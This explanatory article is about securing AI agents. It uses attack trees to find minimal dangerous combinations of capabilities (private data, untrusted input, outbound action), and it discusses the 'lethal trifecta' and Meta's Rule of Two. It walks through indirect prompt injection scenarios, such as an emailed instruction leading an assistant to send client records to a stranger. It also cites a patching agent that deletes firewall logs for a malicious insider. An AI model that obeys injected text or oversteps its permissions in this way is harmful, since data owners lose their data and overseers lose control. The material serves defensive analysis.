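# Attack trees and dangerous combinations of AI agent capabilities

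## Why can an agent's capabilities be dangerous together and not apart?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which it calls in a loop to carry out a task. The tools may let it read a mailbox, search the web, edit files or send messages. Each of these permissions can be fairly safe on its own, but several together can let an outsider steal data through the agent. Security engineers faced the same problem in older systems, and one way they handle it is with an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it. An analyst can use the tree to find the smallest sets of steps that make the attack possible. Researchers have begun to apply this method to AI agents.

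### How an agent works

The word "agent" had no agreed meaning for years. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported collecting 211 definitions from Twitter users before settling on a short one based on large language models (LLMs): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight. For security, an agent's tools matter more than its degree of independence, and nearly every definition includes tools.

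A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, a developer surrounds the model with a program called a harness. The harness gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. If the model's output contains a tool request, such as a search of the mailbox for the word "invoice", the harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then processes the longer text and produces either another tool request or a final answer.

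The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside services, lets ordinary users connect new tools to an agent, which used to be a programmer's job. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system. The manager has a sensible reason for each connection but never considers what the five let the agent do together.

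The accumulated text, called the model's context, holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and every email, web page and tool result the agent has read. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), many applications combine all of this into one stretch of natural language and cannot reliably keep instructions separate from data. The model has no internal boundary between them either. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them.

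### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this missing boundary by making the model follow instructions in text it was given as data. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it somewhere the system will later read, such as a web page, shared document or email, and needs no access to the system.

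Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that invisible instructions on a web page could affect Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the page with the chat sidebar enabled. Criminals have since used the technique. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both AI assistants and their users.

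Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The standard fix for SQL injection, the parameterised query, guarantees that the database never interprets a user's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that prompt injection may never get an equivalent fix, because a language model has no separate category of "command" to protect. Developers can mark outside text as data, scan it for attacks, or train models to prioritise genuine instructions. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out.

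David C proposed treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. The model fits this description because when injected text leads it to request a tool call, the harness runs that call with the agent's own credentials. The mail server or database receives a valid request from an authorised agent, and the request need not record whose words prompted it. Injected text can therefore trigger any action the agent's permissions allow. In the worst case, David C wrote, the damage equals what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

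That is an upper limit, and many attempts fall short. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) notes that success varies considerably with the wording of the injection and the robustness of the model, though it always requires untrusted data to flow from a source the attacker controls to a sensitive operation. The model's robustness therefore largely determines how often an injection works, while the harm from a successful one depends on the agent's permissions. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that an injection that achieves little against a tightly isolated agent with few tools could expose data or change systems if the agent had broad access to files and stored passwords.

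### Four capabilities and an email assistant

Four capabilities recur in the literature on agent attacks:

- access to private data, meaning anything the owner would not want an outsider to have;
- untrusted input, meaning any text or image reaching the model that an attacker could have written;
- outbound action, meaning any act by which the agent sends information out or changes something outside itself;
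- code execution, meaning the ability to run programs.

Untrusted input belongs with the other capabilities because the owner of a deployment grants it in the same way, by connecting a source. It differs from them in that it gives the agent no new power.

Suppose an accountant sets up an email assistant. At first it only has access to private data. It searches her client files and shows the answers on her screen. It may misread a figure, but no outsider can influence it and it cannot send anything out of the office.

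Now suppose instead that the agent has only untrusted input. It summarises messages that strangers send to a public enquiries address, but cannot open the client files. A stranger could make the agent write a false summary or recommend a fraudulent website, both of which Greshake and colleagues anticipated, but could not use it to get the tax records.

An assistant with only outbound action sends the emails that the accountant types. It might send one to the wrong person, which would disclose what she typed. An assistant with only code execution does calculations in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection and no valuable files, where a bad program can do little harm beyond ruining the calculation.

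Then the accountant gives one assistant the first three capabilities together so that enquiries are answered faster. It reads incoming mail, looks things up in the client files and sends replies. A stranger writes to the enquiries address and, in part of the message, asks the assistant for certain clients' records. If the injection works, the assistant reads the message as part of its normal work, finds the records and sends them to the stranger. The stranger hasn't stolen a password or exploited a programming error, and the accountant had permitted every type of action involved.

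This theft requires all three capabilities. Without untrusted input, the stranger cannot steer the assistant; without private data, the assistant has no records to send; without outbound action, the records go no further than the accountant's screen. A minimal combination is a set of capabilities that is enough to cause a harm, but no longer enough if any one is removed. Willison's name for this one, the "lethal trifecta", has become common in security guidance.

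The Frontier Model Forum's brief uses almost the same example. In February 2023, when few such products existed, Greshake and colleagues had already mentioned assistants that read emails, access personal data and send emails as a possible target. Errico and colleagues describe the general pattern as a bridge between three systems: one from which the agent picks up the attacker's instructions, one that holds the sensitive data, and one through which the data leaves. The attacker may have no access to the second system except through the agent.

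An assistant with only two of the capabilities can't be used for this theft, but it can still cause other harms. With untrusted input and outbound action but no client files, it could forward a stranger's injected instructions to the accountant's contacts, whose assistants might pass them on again. Greshake and colleagues compared this to a computer worm. With private data and outbound action, it could attach the wrong client's file to a reply with no attacker involved. Errico and colleagues class an agent that causes harm in this way as an "inadvertent adversary". Which combinations are dangerous therefore depends on the harm, so the analyst needs a separate list for each one.

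This helps explain why published advice can seem to disagree about how many capabilities make a dangerous combination. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, warns about a combination of two, access to sensitive data and the ability to send data externally. But the guide also tells readers to assume that an agent's context is untrusted, so it includes the third, exposure to untrusted content, as an assumption.

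Code execution can stand in for other capabilities. A program can send data out if it has a network connection, and read private files if it has access to the disk. If the accountant withdraws the email-sending tool but still lets the assistant run programs on a connected machine, the assistant still has outbound action. The other example in OpenAI's guide is a shell (a tool for running commands) with unrestricted network access, which can bypass controls on more specific tools.

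The inbox holds both confidential letters from clients and messages from strangers, so a single tool for reading it gives the assistant private data and untrusted input. An owner who counts tools would find only two in the dangerous version of the assistant, one to read mail and one to send it.

### Two meanings of "capability"

Here, a capability is something a deployment lets the agent do or be exposed to. Much writing on AI instead uses the word for a skill of the model, such as writing working code or solving equations. Every version of the accountant's assistant ran on the same model, with the same skills, and differed only in its permissions.

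*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a framework for governing agents, uses the word in nearly this way, for the actions that a system can carry out with its tools and resources. By contrast, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "capabilities" only for what the AI system could do at its limit. It calls the opportunities that the system's surroundings provide "affordances", which permissions then narrow. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes what an agent can technically do from what it has authority to do. Its example is a research agent that could construct a valid order to a stockbroker but isn't authorised to place one.

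A list of combinations should count anything the surrounding software would let the agent do as a capability. Telling the accountant's assistant never to email client records doesn't remove its ability to do so, because an injection may override the instruction. A mail server that refuses every recipient outside an approved list does restrict that ability. The model's skill also matters somewhat, because a more skilful model may find uses for its tools that the owner did not foresee.

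### What a systematic answer would need

The accountant's assistant is simple enough to check by hand, but larger deployments have too many combinations for that. Twenty capabilities form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and just over a million possible sets in all. OpenAI's guide tells security teams to review capabilities "alone and in combination", but it offers its two pairs as examples and gives no procedure for finding other dangerous combinations.

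In a request for information published in January 2026, the US standards institute NIST asked about risks that arise when developers combine a model's outputs with the functions of other software. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among respondents that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber security agencies said that analysing components one at a time is insufficient because risks often come from the interactions between them.

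Attack trees are an obvious candidate for a formal method that could list the dangerous combinations before an attacker finds them, because they represent combinations. A useful list would have to meet three conditions, and agents make each of them hard to meet.

The list of steps must be complete, because leaving out a step also leaves out every combination that includes it. Some actions send data out without appearing to. For example, an agent can disclose data by opening a web link if an attacker has arranged for the address to contain the data, a method the Frontier Model Forum describes as common. Lists also go out of date, as when an update gives a read-only connection write access. The steps in a combination need not all be available at the same time. If an agent stores an injected instruction in its long-term memory, the instruction can take effect in a later task, when the agent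 has different permissions and the original message is gone.

An attack tree must also show correctly which steps an attacker needs together and which are alternatives. Suppose the accountant insists on approving each outgoing email. OpenAI points out that this kind of approval limits sending but does not undo the agent's reading or prevent disclosure by another permitted route, so an analyst would be wrong to mark outbound action as blocked. The order of the steps is also a problem. A reviewer can trace the possible paths through conventional software before it runs, but Errico and colleagues observe that nobody can determine in advance the exact sequence of tools an agent will call. They list formal methods for such systems among the open research questions.

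Finally, the conclusions must still hold after attackers adapt. A filter that blocks known attack phrases may stop past injections but miss new ones, since, as David C notes, there are endless ways to rephrase an injection. If the accountant removes one way of sending data out, a determined attacker will look for another. An analyst who declares an assistant safe because a filter stopped every attack in a test is assuming that attackers will not change their wording. Showing that the assistant cannot open the client files by any route avoids that assumption, but it depends on the analyst having found every route.

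## How does an attack tree yield minimal combinations?

An attack tree shows the routes to one harm, and an analyst can turn it into a list of minimal combinations by a fixed procedure. The idea comes from reliability engineering. To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from an accident, such as the loss of cooling in a reactor, and traces its possible causes down to the failures of single parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a handbook on fault trees in January 1981. An attack tree has the same shape, but the event at the top is the attacker's goal and the events at the bottom are the attacker's actions.

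### From fault trees to attack trees

*Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) traces the first trees of this kind in computer security to Jonathan Weiss, who introduced "threat logic trees" in 1991. Edward Amoroso described similar threat trees in a 1994 textbook. According to *Attack Tree Origins*, a history by the attack-tree software vendor Amenaza, Amoroso first came across the idea on a project with colleagues from defence and intelligence.

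Unger and colleagues credit the name "attack tree" to *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998), which came out of a group that the US National Security Agency sponsored. In its method, analysts describe possible attackers by their resources, access and tolerance of risk, and consider countermeasures only for attacks that fit one of these descriptions. Bruce Schneier, one of the paper's four authors, had applied in December 1996 for a patent on calculating with attack trees.

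Schneier (1999) brought the method to a wide readership with *Attack Trees*, a magazine article for programmers. The attacker's goal in the article is to open a safe, which they can do by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging for a faulty installation. Learning the combination divides further into finding it written down or getting it from the owner, and so on until no step needs breaking down. Schneier explained the method by example and left the definitions informal. Mauw and Oostdijk (2005) defined attack trees formally in *Foundations of Attack Trees* to settle when two trees describe the same attacks and which calculations on a tree are valid.

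### Gates and the structure function

The root, at the top of the tree, is the goal, and the leaves at the bottom are the basic steps. Every node in between is a subgoal with a gate, a rule for how the nodes directly below it (its children) combine. The attacker reaches an OR gate by reaching at least one child, as with the four ways into the safe. An AND gate requires reaching every child. Schneier's example of an AND gate is eavesdropping, which requires the attacker to be listening and the owner to say the combination aloud.

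Some later authors add a sequential AND gate, or SAND, which requires all its children to happen in order from left to right. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) illustrates it with a lucky pickpocket, who walks beside the victim before a traffic accident happens. The accident doesn't help the thief if it happens first.

For trees with only AND and OR gates, Budde and Stoelinga define success with a structure function. Let *A* be the set of basic steps that the attacker carries out, and let *v* be any node. The function *f*(*v*, *A*) equals 1 if the attacker reaches *v* and 0 otherwise:

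- if *v* is a basic step, *f*(*v*, *A*) = 1 exactly when *v* belongs to *A*;
- if *v* is an OR gate, *f*(*v*, *A*) = 1 exactly when *f*(*u*, *A*) = 1 for at least one child *u*;
- if *v* is an AND gate, *f*(*v*, *A*) = 1 exactly when *f*(*u*, *A*) = 1 for every child *u*.

A set of steps is a successful attack if the function equals 1 at the root. A successful attack is minimal if no smaller set inside it succeeds. "Minimal attack" and "minimal combination" therefore mean the same thing.

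In such a tree, adding steps to a successful attack never makes it fail. Budde and Stoelinga call this property coherence. A set of steps therefore succeeds exactly when it contains a minimal attack, and the list of minimal attacks is enough to determine which sets succeed.

The definitions work equally well if the leaves are an agent's capabilities. The theft from the accountant's client files is then an AND gate over private data, untrusted input and outbound action, and its only minimal combination is all three. Because the owner grants these capabilities, a minimal combination now lists what the owner must have allowed before the attack becomes possible, rather than the steps an attacker must carry out.

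An attack–defence tree also has nodes for countermeasures. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) gives the example of an attack on a server. An insider can attack it with an internal connection and a colleague's credentials, an outsider can attack it over the network, or a thief can carry the machine away. The defender adds a firewall to the outsider's branch. An attack on a defended node succeeds only if the attacker's actions work and the defence does not. If every action works, including the firewall, the outsider fails but the insider and the thief still succeed. The firewall therefore removes one of the three minimal combinations, and the attacker can still win with either of the other two.

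This calculation treats the firewall as either working or not working. If an analyst enters an imperfect prompt injection filter as a working defence, the calculation deletes combinations that an attacker can still use.

### Expanding a tree into minimal combinations

Budde and Stoelinga's running example is a tree for obtaining someone's PIN. The attacker can either steal a notebook that contains it (*n*) or carry out a cryptographic attack, which requires both intercepting transactions (*t*) and exploiting weak encryption (*p*). In symbols, the tree is OR(*n*, AND(*t*, *p*)).

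The search for minimal attacks starts with a single set that contains only the root, and replaces gates with their children until only basic steps remain. Replacing an OR gate splits its set into several, one for each child, while replacing an AND gate puts all its children into the same set. Here the OR gate at the root produces two sets, one with *n* and one with the cryptographic attack. The AND gate then turns the second into {*t*, *p*}. The resulting sets, {*n*} and {*t*, *p*}, are both minimal because neither contains the other.

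The structure function gives the same result. The three basic steps form eight possible sets, including the empty set, and five succeed: {*n*}, {*n*, *t*}, {*n*, *p*}, {*t*, *p*} and {*n*, *t*, *p*}. Every successful set contains {*n*} or {*t*, *p*}. Budde and Stoelinga list only three successful attacks, leaving out {*n*, *t*} and {*n*, *p*}, but this error does not affect the minimal attacks.

Some trees need one more operation. Another of Budde and Stoelinga's examples is AND(OR(*a*, *b*), OR(*b*, *c*)), in which the step *b* appears under both OR gates. The expansion goes as follows:

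1. The AND gate gives one set with two gates in it: {OR(*a*, *b*), OR(*b*, *c*)}.
2. The first OR gate splits this set in two: {*a*, OR(*b*, *c*)} and {*b*, OR(*b*, *c*)}.
3. The second OR gate splits each of those in two: {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*}, {*b*} and {*b*, *c*}.

In the third line, choosing *b* at both gates gives {*b*}, because a set holds each member once. The sets {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*} both contain {*b*}, so an attacker who can do *b* doesn't need the extra step. Deleting these two sets leaves two minimal attacks, {*b*} and {*a*, *c*}.

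In *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) proved that the expansion yields exactly the minimal attacks if no node has more than one parent, so the deletion is unnecessary. If branches share a step, the expansion still yields every minimal attack but may also yield successful attacks that are not minimal, which must then be deleted.

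An analyst can draw the same attacks in several ways, such as by grouping them under different subgoals. Mauw and Oostdijk showed that the grouping doesn't affect the result. They reduced expansion to two rewriting rules, which roughly correspond to the treatment of AND and OR above, and proved that the rewriting always finishes with the same result. Two trees describe the same attacks exactly when the rules can turn one into the other. Their example, a tree for getting a free lunch, expands into six attacks, including ordering a meal and leaving through the bathroom window.

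Mauw and Oostdijk keep the larger sets. For the tree OR(*a*, AND(*a*, *b*)), they would keep both {*a*} and {*a*, *b*}, while Budde and Stoelinga would keep only {*a*}. Deleting the larger sets does not affect the answer to whether a harm is possible, but it can affect an estimate of the worst damage because, as Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note, an attacker who carries out every step may do more damage than one who stops at a minimal attack.

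The list of minimal combinations is exact only for the tree as drawn, and none of these proofs can establish whether that tree is complete. Schneier tells analysts to think of every attack on the goal, repeat the process for each subgoal, and then give the tree to someone else to add to, possibly over several months. He conceded that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack".

### Calculating cost and probability from the leaves up

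Analysts can find the cheapest or most likely attack without listing the attacks. They give each basic step a value and work up the tree, combining the children's values at each gate. For cost, Schneier's rule is that an OR gate takes the cost of its cheapest child, because the attacker can choose, and an AND gate takes the sum of its children's costs, because the attacker must pay for all of them.

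In the safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Schneier then supposes the owner pays this person more, which raises the bribe to $80,000. The cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because threatening the person is now cheaper than bribing them.

Other measures follow the same pattern with different operations. Budde and Stoelinga's list includes these:

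| Measure | At an OR gate | At an AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | minimum | sum |
| Shortest time, one step after another | minimum | sum |
| Shortest time, steps in parallel | minimum | maximum |
| Lowest skill that suffices | minimum | maximum |
| Greatest damage | maximum | sum |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | maximum | product |

In the PIN tree, stealing the notebook is assumed to take 1 unit of time, intercepting transactions 100 and breaking the weak encryption 0. The AND gate adds the times for interception and breaking the encryption, which gives 100. The OR gate takes the smaller of 1 and 100, so the fastest attack takes 1 unit. The assumed probabilities are 0.07 for the theft, 0.95 for the interception and 0.01 for breaking the encryption. The cryptographic attack requires both interception and breaking the encryption, so its probability is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095,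 and the theft is the most likely attack, at 0.07.

That figure is the chance that the best single attack works. The chance that at least one attack works is higher. If the steps succeed or fail independently, it is 0.07 + 0.0095 − (0.07 × 0.0095), or about 0.079. Independence is a strong assumption, since an attacker who manages one step may well have the skill or access for the next.

Mauw and Oostdijk found that for upward calculation to be valid, the AND operation must distribute over the OR operation, as multiplication distributes over addition. Cost meets this condition because adding *x* to the smaller of *y* and *z* gives the same result as taking the smaller of *x* + *y* and *x* + *z*. When the condition holds and no step feeds more than one branch, the calculation gives the same answer as expanding the tree and comparing all the attacks.

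Working upwards is also far quicker, because it visits each node once. Suppose a tree has an AND gate at the root, twenty OR gates below it, and two basic steps under each OR gate. The tree has only 61 nodes, but the attacker has two choices at each OR gate, so there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, minimal attacks. A computer can find the cheapest almost instantly by working upwards, while a full list would be too long for anyone to read. *ADTool* (Kordy, Kordy and colleagues, 2013) describes free software that calculates in this way and easily handles trees of a few thousand nodes.

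### When one step feeds several branches

Real attack trees often have steps that serve more than one subgoal, as the accountant's tool for reading her inbox did. Such a step has more than one parent, so the diagram is strictly a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree, but most authors still call it an attack tree.

Calculating upward can give the wrong answer on these diagrams. Budde and Stoelinga use the example AND(OR(*a*, *b*), OR(*b*, *c*)), where *a* costs 3, *b* costs 1 and *c* costs 4. Each OR gate takes the cost of its cheaper option, which is *b* in both cases, and the AND gate adds the two costs to get 2. But doing *b* once satisfies both OR gates, so the cheapest attack costs 1. The calculation counts *b* twice because the value at a gate depends only on the nodes below it and doesn't record which steps produced it.

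Whether 2 is a mistake depends on what the shared step means. Mauw and Oostdijk let branches share a node to express that the attacker performs it more than once. So 2 is correct if *b* is a bribe that must be paid at each of two doors, but the answer is 1 if *b* is a key that opens both. Capabilities are like the key, because once the owner has connected the inbox, the agent can use it for every branch. ADTool gives steps with the same name the same value, which keeps the inputs consistent, but the upward calculation can still add that value twice.

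Some measures avoid this problem. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that upward calculation stays correct on shared diagrams if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged and adding steps to an attack never improves its value. The lowest sufficient skill level meets both conditions, since needing the same skill twice requires no more skill than needing it once. Possibility, where each step is either available or not, also meets both.

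Checking one deployment against a finished tree is therefore easy. An analyst marks the capabilities that the deployment has and evaluates the structure function from the leaves up, however many branches share a step. Finding the smallest dangerous set is much harder. Budde and Stoelinga proved that computing the smallest minimal attack in a diagram with shared steps is NP-hard, even with only AND and OR gates. If a method could solve every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the diagram's size), it would also lead to polynomial-time methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one.

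Their proof starts from one of those problems, satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables meets a list of conditions. In the corresponding attack tree, each variable has two basic steps, one for "true" and one for "false". The root is an AND gate. Its children are an OR gate for each variable, which joins that variable's two steps, and an OR gate for each condition, which joins the steps that would satisfy it. Every successful attack needs at least one step per variable, and an attack with exactly one step per variable exists only if some choice of values meets all the conditions. Anyone who could quickly find the smallest attack could therefore quickly solve satisfiability.

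Budde and Stoelinga also concluded that no algorithm can be asymptotically faster than theirs, which can take exponential time. NP-hardness alone does not prove this. It rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but it does not rule out one whose running time falls between polynomial and exponential.

Their own algorithm converts the diagram into a binary decision diagram, which represents it as yes-or-no questions about the basic steps in a fixed order and merges questions that lead to the same outcomes. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, the first question is whether the attacker does *b*. If so, the attack succeeds at a cost of 1. If not, the attacker needs both *a* and *c*, at a cost of 3 + 4 = 7. The minimum cost is therefore 1. This is correct because no path through the questions includes the same step twice. The paths that end in success also give the minimal attacks,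 {*b*} and {*a*, *c*}.

A decision diagram can grow exponentially with the number of basic steps, and its size depends on the order of the questions, but Budde and Stoelinga report that attack trees and fault trees often have small diagrams. An earlier algorithm by Kordy and Wideł takes time exponential only in the number of shared steps, so a large attack tree with few shared steps remains manageable. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues showed that an analyst can solve any part separately if it connects to the rest only through its top node, then treat it as a single step. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the attack tree for one modest deployment may be much easier to analyze.

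Efficient calculation works for trees with ordered steps (sequential AND gates) as long as branches share no steps. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left the case of shared steps open in 2022. Agent attacks tend to have both ordered and shared steps, since the agent must read the injected text before it sends anything out, and one tool may serve several stages.

The analyst can avoid this problem when listing capabilities by replacing each sequential gate with an ordinary AND. Every attack that succeeds in the right order also succeeds when order does not matter, so the simpler tree misses no dangerous set, though it may include sets that could never work in the required order. The replacement does not work for calculating attack times, because they depend on which steps can run in parallel.

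### Two opposite meanings of "cut set"

Fault-tree analysts call a minimal combination a minimal cut set. Some security writers use "cut set" for the opposite, a set of steps whose removal prevents the harm. Both uses come from the idea of cutting a path, which leads to a working system in fault-tree analysis and to the harm in the security usage.

Reliability engineers often picture a system as a network that works as long as one path of working parts runs from end to end. A cut set is a set of parts whose failure breaks every path and so brings the system down. In a fault tree, it is a set of basic events that together cause the accident, and in an attack tree, a set of steps that together achieve the attacker's goal. Other writers start with a map of the attacker's routes to the harm, and for them a cut set is a set of steps whose prevention blocks every route and keeps the system safe.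 The unambiguous term for this second kind is "blocking set". Fault-tree analysts call it a "path set" because the system has a working path as long as none of the set's events occurs.

Confusing the two meanings could lead to a serious mistake. In the PIN example, {*t*, *p*} is a cut set in the fault-tree sense. A reader who took it for a blocking set would prevent the interception of transactions and fix the encryption, but leave the notebook where a thief could take it.

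In a coherent tree, a set of steps is a blocking set if and only if it contains at least one member of every minimal combination. If it missed one entirely, all the steps of that combination would remain available and the attacker could still succeed. If it includes a member of each, removing those steps leaves no minimal combination complete, and every successful attack contains a complete one. A blocking set is minimal if dropping any member would make it miss at least one minimal combination.

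For the PIN tree, the minimal combinations are {*n*} and {*t*, *p*}. Every blocking set must include *n* and at least one of *t* and *p*, so the minimal blocking sets are {*n*, *t*} and {*n*, *p*}. For the theft from the accountant, each of the three capabilities is a minimal blocking set on its own. Which capability the owner should give up depends on what the agent is for.

An analyst can also obtain the blocking sets directly from the tree by swapping the AND and OR gates and then expanding it as before. This works because the defender must block every child of an OR gate but only one child of an AND gate. The PIN tree becomes AND(*n*, OR(*t*, *p*)), which expands to {*n*, *t*} and {*n*, *p*}. The swapped tree has the same shared steps as the original, so finding the smallest blocking set is also NP-hard.

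Counting the cost of defence attack by attack can give too high a figure. Mauw and Oostdijk consider a measure that adds up the cost of the cheapest way to stop each attack. Suppose that every basic step in their free-lunch tree costs one unit to prevent. The tree expands into six attacks, so the total is six. But two of them begin with ordering a meal and differ only in how the attacker leaves the restaurant. Preventing the order stops both, so five units are enough. Calculating the same measure upwards on the tree as drawn gives five, because the order appears only once there. Mauw and Oostdijk use this measure as their example of breaking the distributive rule, which means its value can depend on how the analyst drew the tree.

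## Which combinations do the published rules call dangerous?

A developer without an attack tree can still check an agent against a published rule. The two best-known rules are Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", published in June 2025, and Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published that October. Each names one dangerous combination of three conditions, so each amounts to an attack tree with a single AND gate.

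### The lethal trifecta

The trifecta consists of private data, untrusted content and external communication, the combination that exposed the accountant's client files. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) defines these conditions broadly. Untrusted content includes anything that could bring an attacker's text or images to the model. External communication includes any web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link the agent offers the user.

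Willison wrote mainly for people who connect tools themselves. The maker of a finished product can fix a leak that a researcher reports, but no vendor can do that for a set of tools that a user has combined. Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks. Willison considers that a failing grade in web security, because an attacker will keep looking for the other 5%. He advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. His rule covers only the theft of private data.

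### The Rule of Two and its ancestor

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) has a wider aim, which is to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection in general. It allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means writing or overwriting something, such as a file or a database record. A new session starts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. Its actions must be subject to a person's approval or another reliable check.

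Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an assistant much like the accountant's. Its developer can remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The developer can remove C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person checks the draft.

Meta applies the rule differently to other jobs. A travel assistant that searches the web and holds personal details must ask before it books anything. A research assistant that browses freely gets a sandboxed browser without the user's logins. A coding agent that changes production systems (those that run a company's live services) reads only material whose authors the company has traced.

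Meta took the name and form of the rule partly from the Chromium browser project. Willison (2025) noted in *Chromium Docs* that the project adopted a similar policy in 2019. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Unsafe languages such as C and C++ allow programming errors that corrupt memory, which attackers can exploit. The Chrome security team will generally not approve a new feature that combines all three.

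Chromium's programmers can remove the underlying defect by replacing code written in an unsafe language. For example, they replaced a C++ parser for JSON, a common data format, with one written in Rust, and they now let the Rust parser handle untrusted data at high privilege. In an agent, the corresponding defect is the model's tendency to obey injected text, which developers cannot simply replace. Meta assumes this defect in its rule and splits privilege into two conditions, access and action. Meta wrote that the rule applies until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

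Anthropic reported progress towards that point in August 2026. It hired an outside firm to test recent models in its coding tool, Claude Code, with 72 injection scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. An Anthropic employee said the company should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, wanted more independent confirmation and still preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

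### The rules as AND gates

Allowing at most two of three conditions is the same as forbidding all three together, so the two rules have the same logical form. They differ in what counts as meeting a condition:

- data theft = AND(untrusted input, private data, external communication);
- severe harm = AND(untrusted input, OR(private data, sensitive system), OR(external communication, state change)).

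Expanding the second expression gives four minimal combinations, all of which include untrusted input:

| Access | Action | Example of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | External communication | The agent sends client files to a stranger (the trifecta) |
| Private data | State change | The agent alters or deletes client files |
| Sensitive system | External communication | The agent sends phishing messages from the owner's mail account |
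| Sensitive system | State change | The agent changes a company's production system |

The last three need not involve theft. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of 284 attacks on agents, gives some support for including them, because 52 of the 70 attacks in one of its classes sought an unauthorised action. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study and publish, so they do not show how often criminals attempt such attacks.

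Some writers have since used the older term, "lethal trifecta", for this broader case. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, Microsoft's analysis of the personal assistant OpenClaw applied it to a version whose third condition was the ability to communicate with external services and act on them. Readers therefore need to check which version a writer means.

### Are two conditions safe?

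Willison welcomed the Rule of Two within days. In *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025), he wrote that adding state change solved the one problem with his own rule, which covered only data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which showed the three conditions as overlapping circles and labelled the overlap of any two "safe". He pointed out that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change state can still do harm, even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He conceded that making an exception for that pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

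Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that do not matter to the user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the overlaps' label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reading resolves the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. If B covers every system where a change could do serious harm, then an agent without B cannot do serious harm, almost by definition, but the developer must still work out which systems those are. B and C also stop being separate permissions, because a tool that can write to a sensitive system provides both. An agent that reads untrusted text needs only one such tool to meet all three conditions.

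The boundary of C is also unclear. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, asks whether changing state includes changing the agent's own internal state. If it does, an agent has C even if the only thing it can change is its own long-term memory.

Whether an agent meets condition A depends on whom its owner counts as untrusted. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on agents, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software patches to delete the firewall logs as well. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. An owner who counted only text from outside the organisation as untrusted would have missed this risk.

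Meta says the rule does not address an agent's mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. It describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving a program no more access than it needs. It also warns that a design that follows the rule can fail if a user confirms a warning without thinking.

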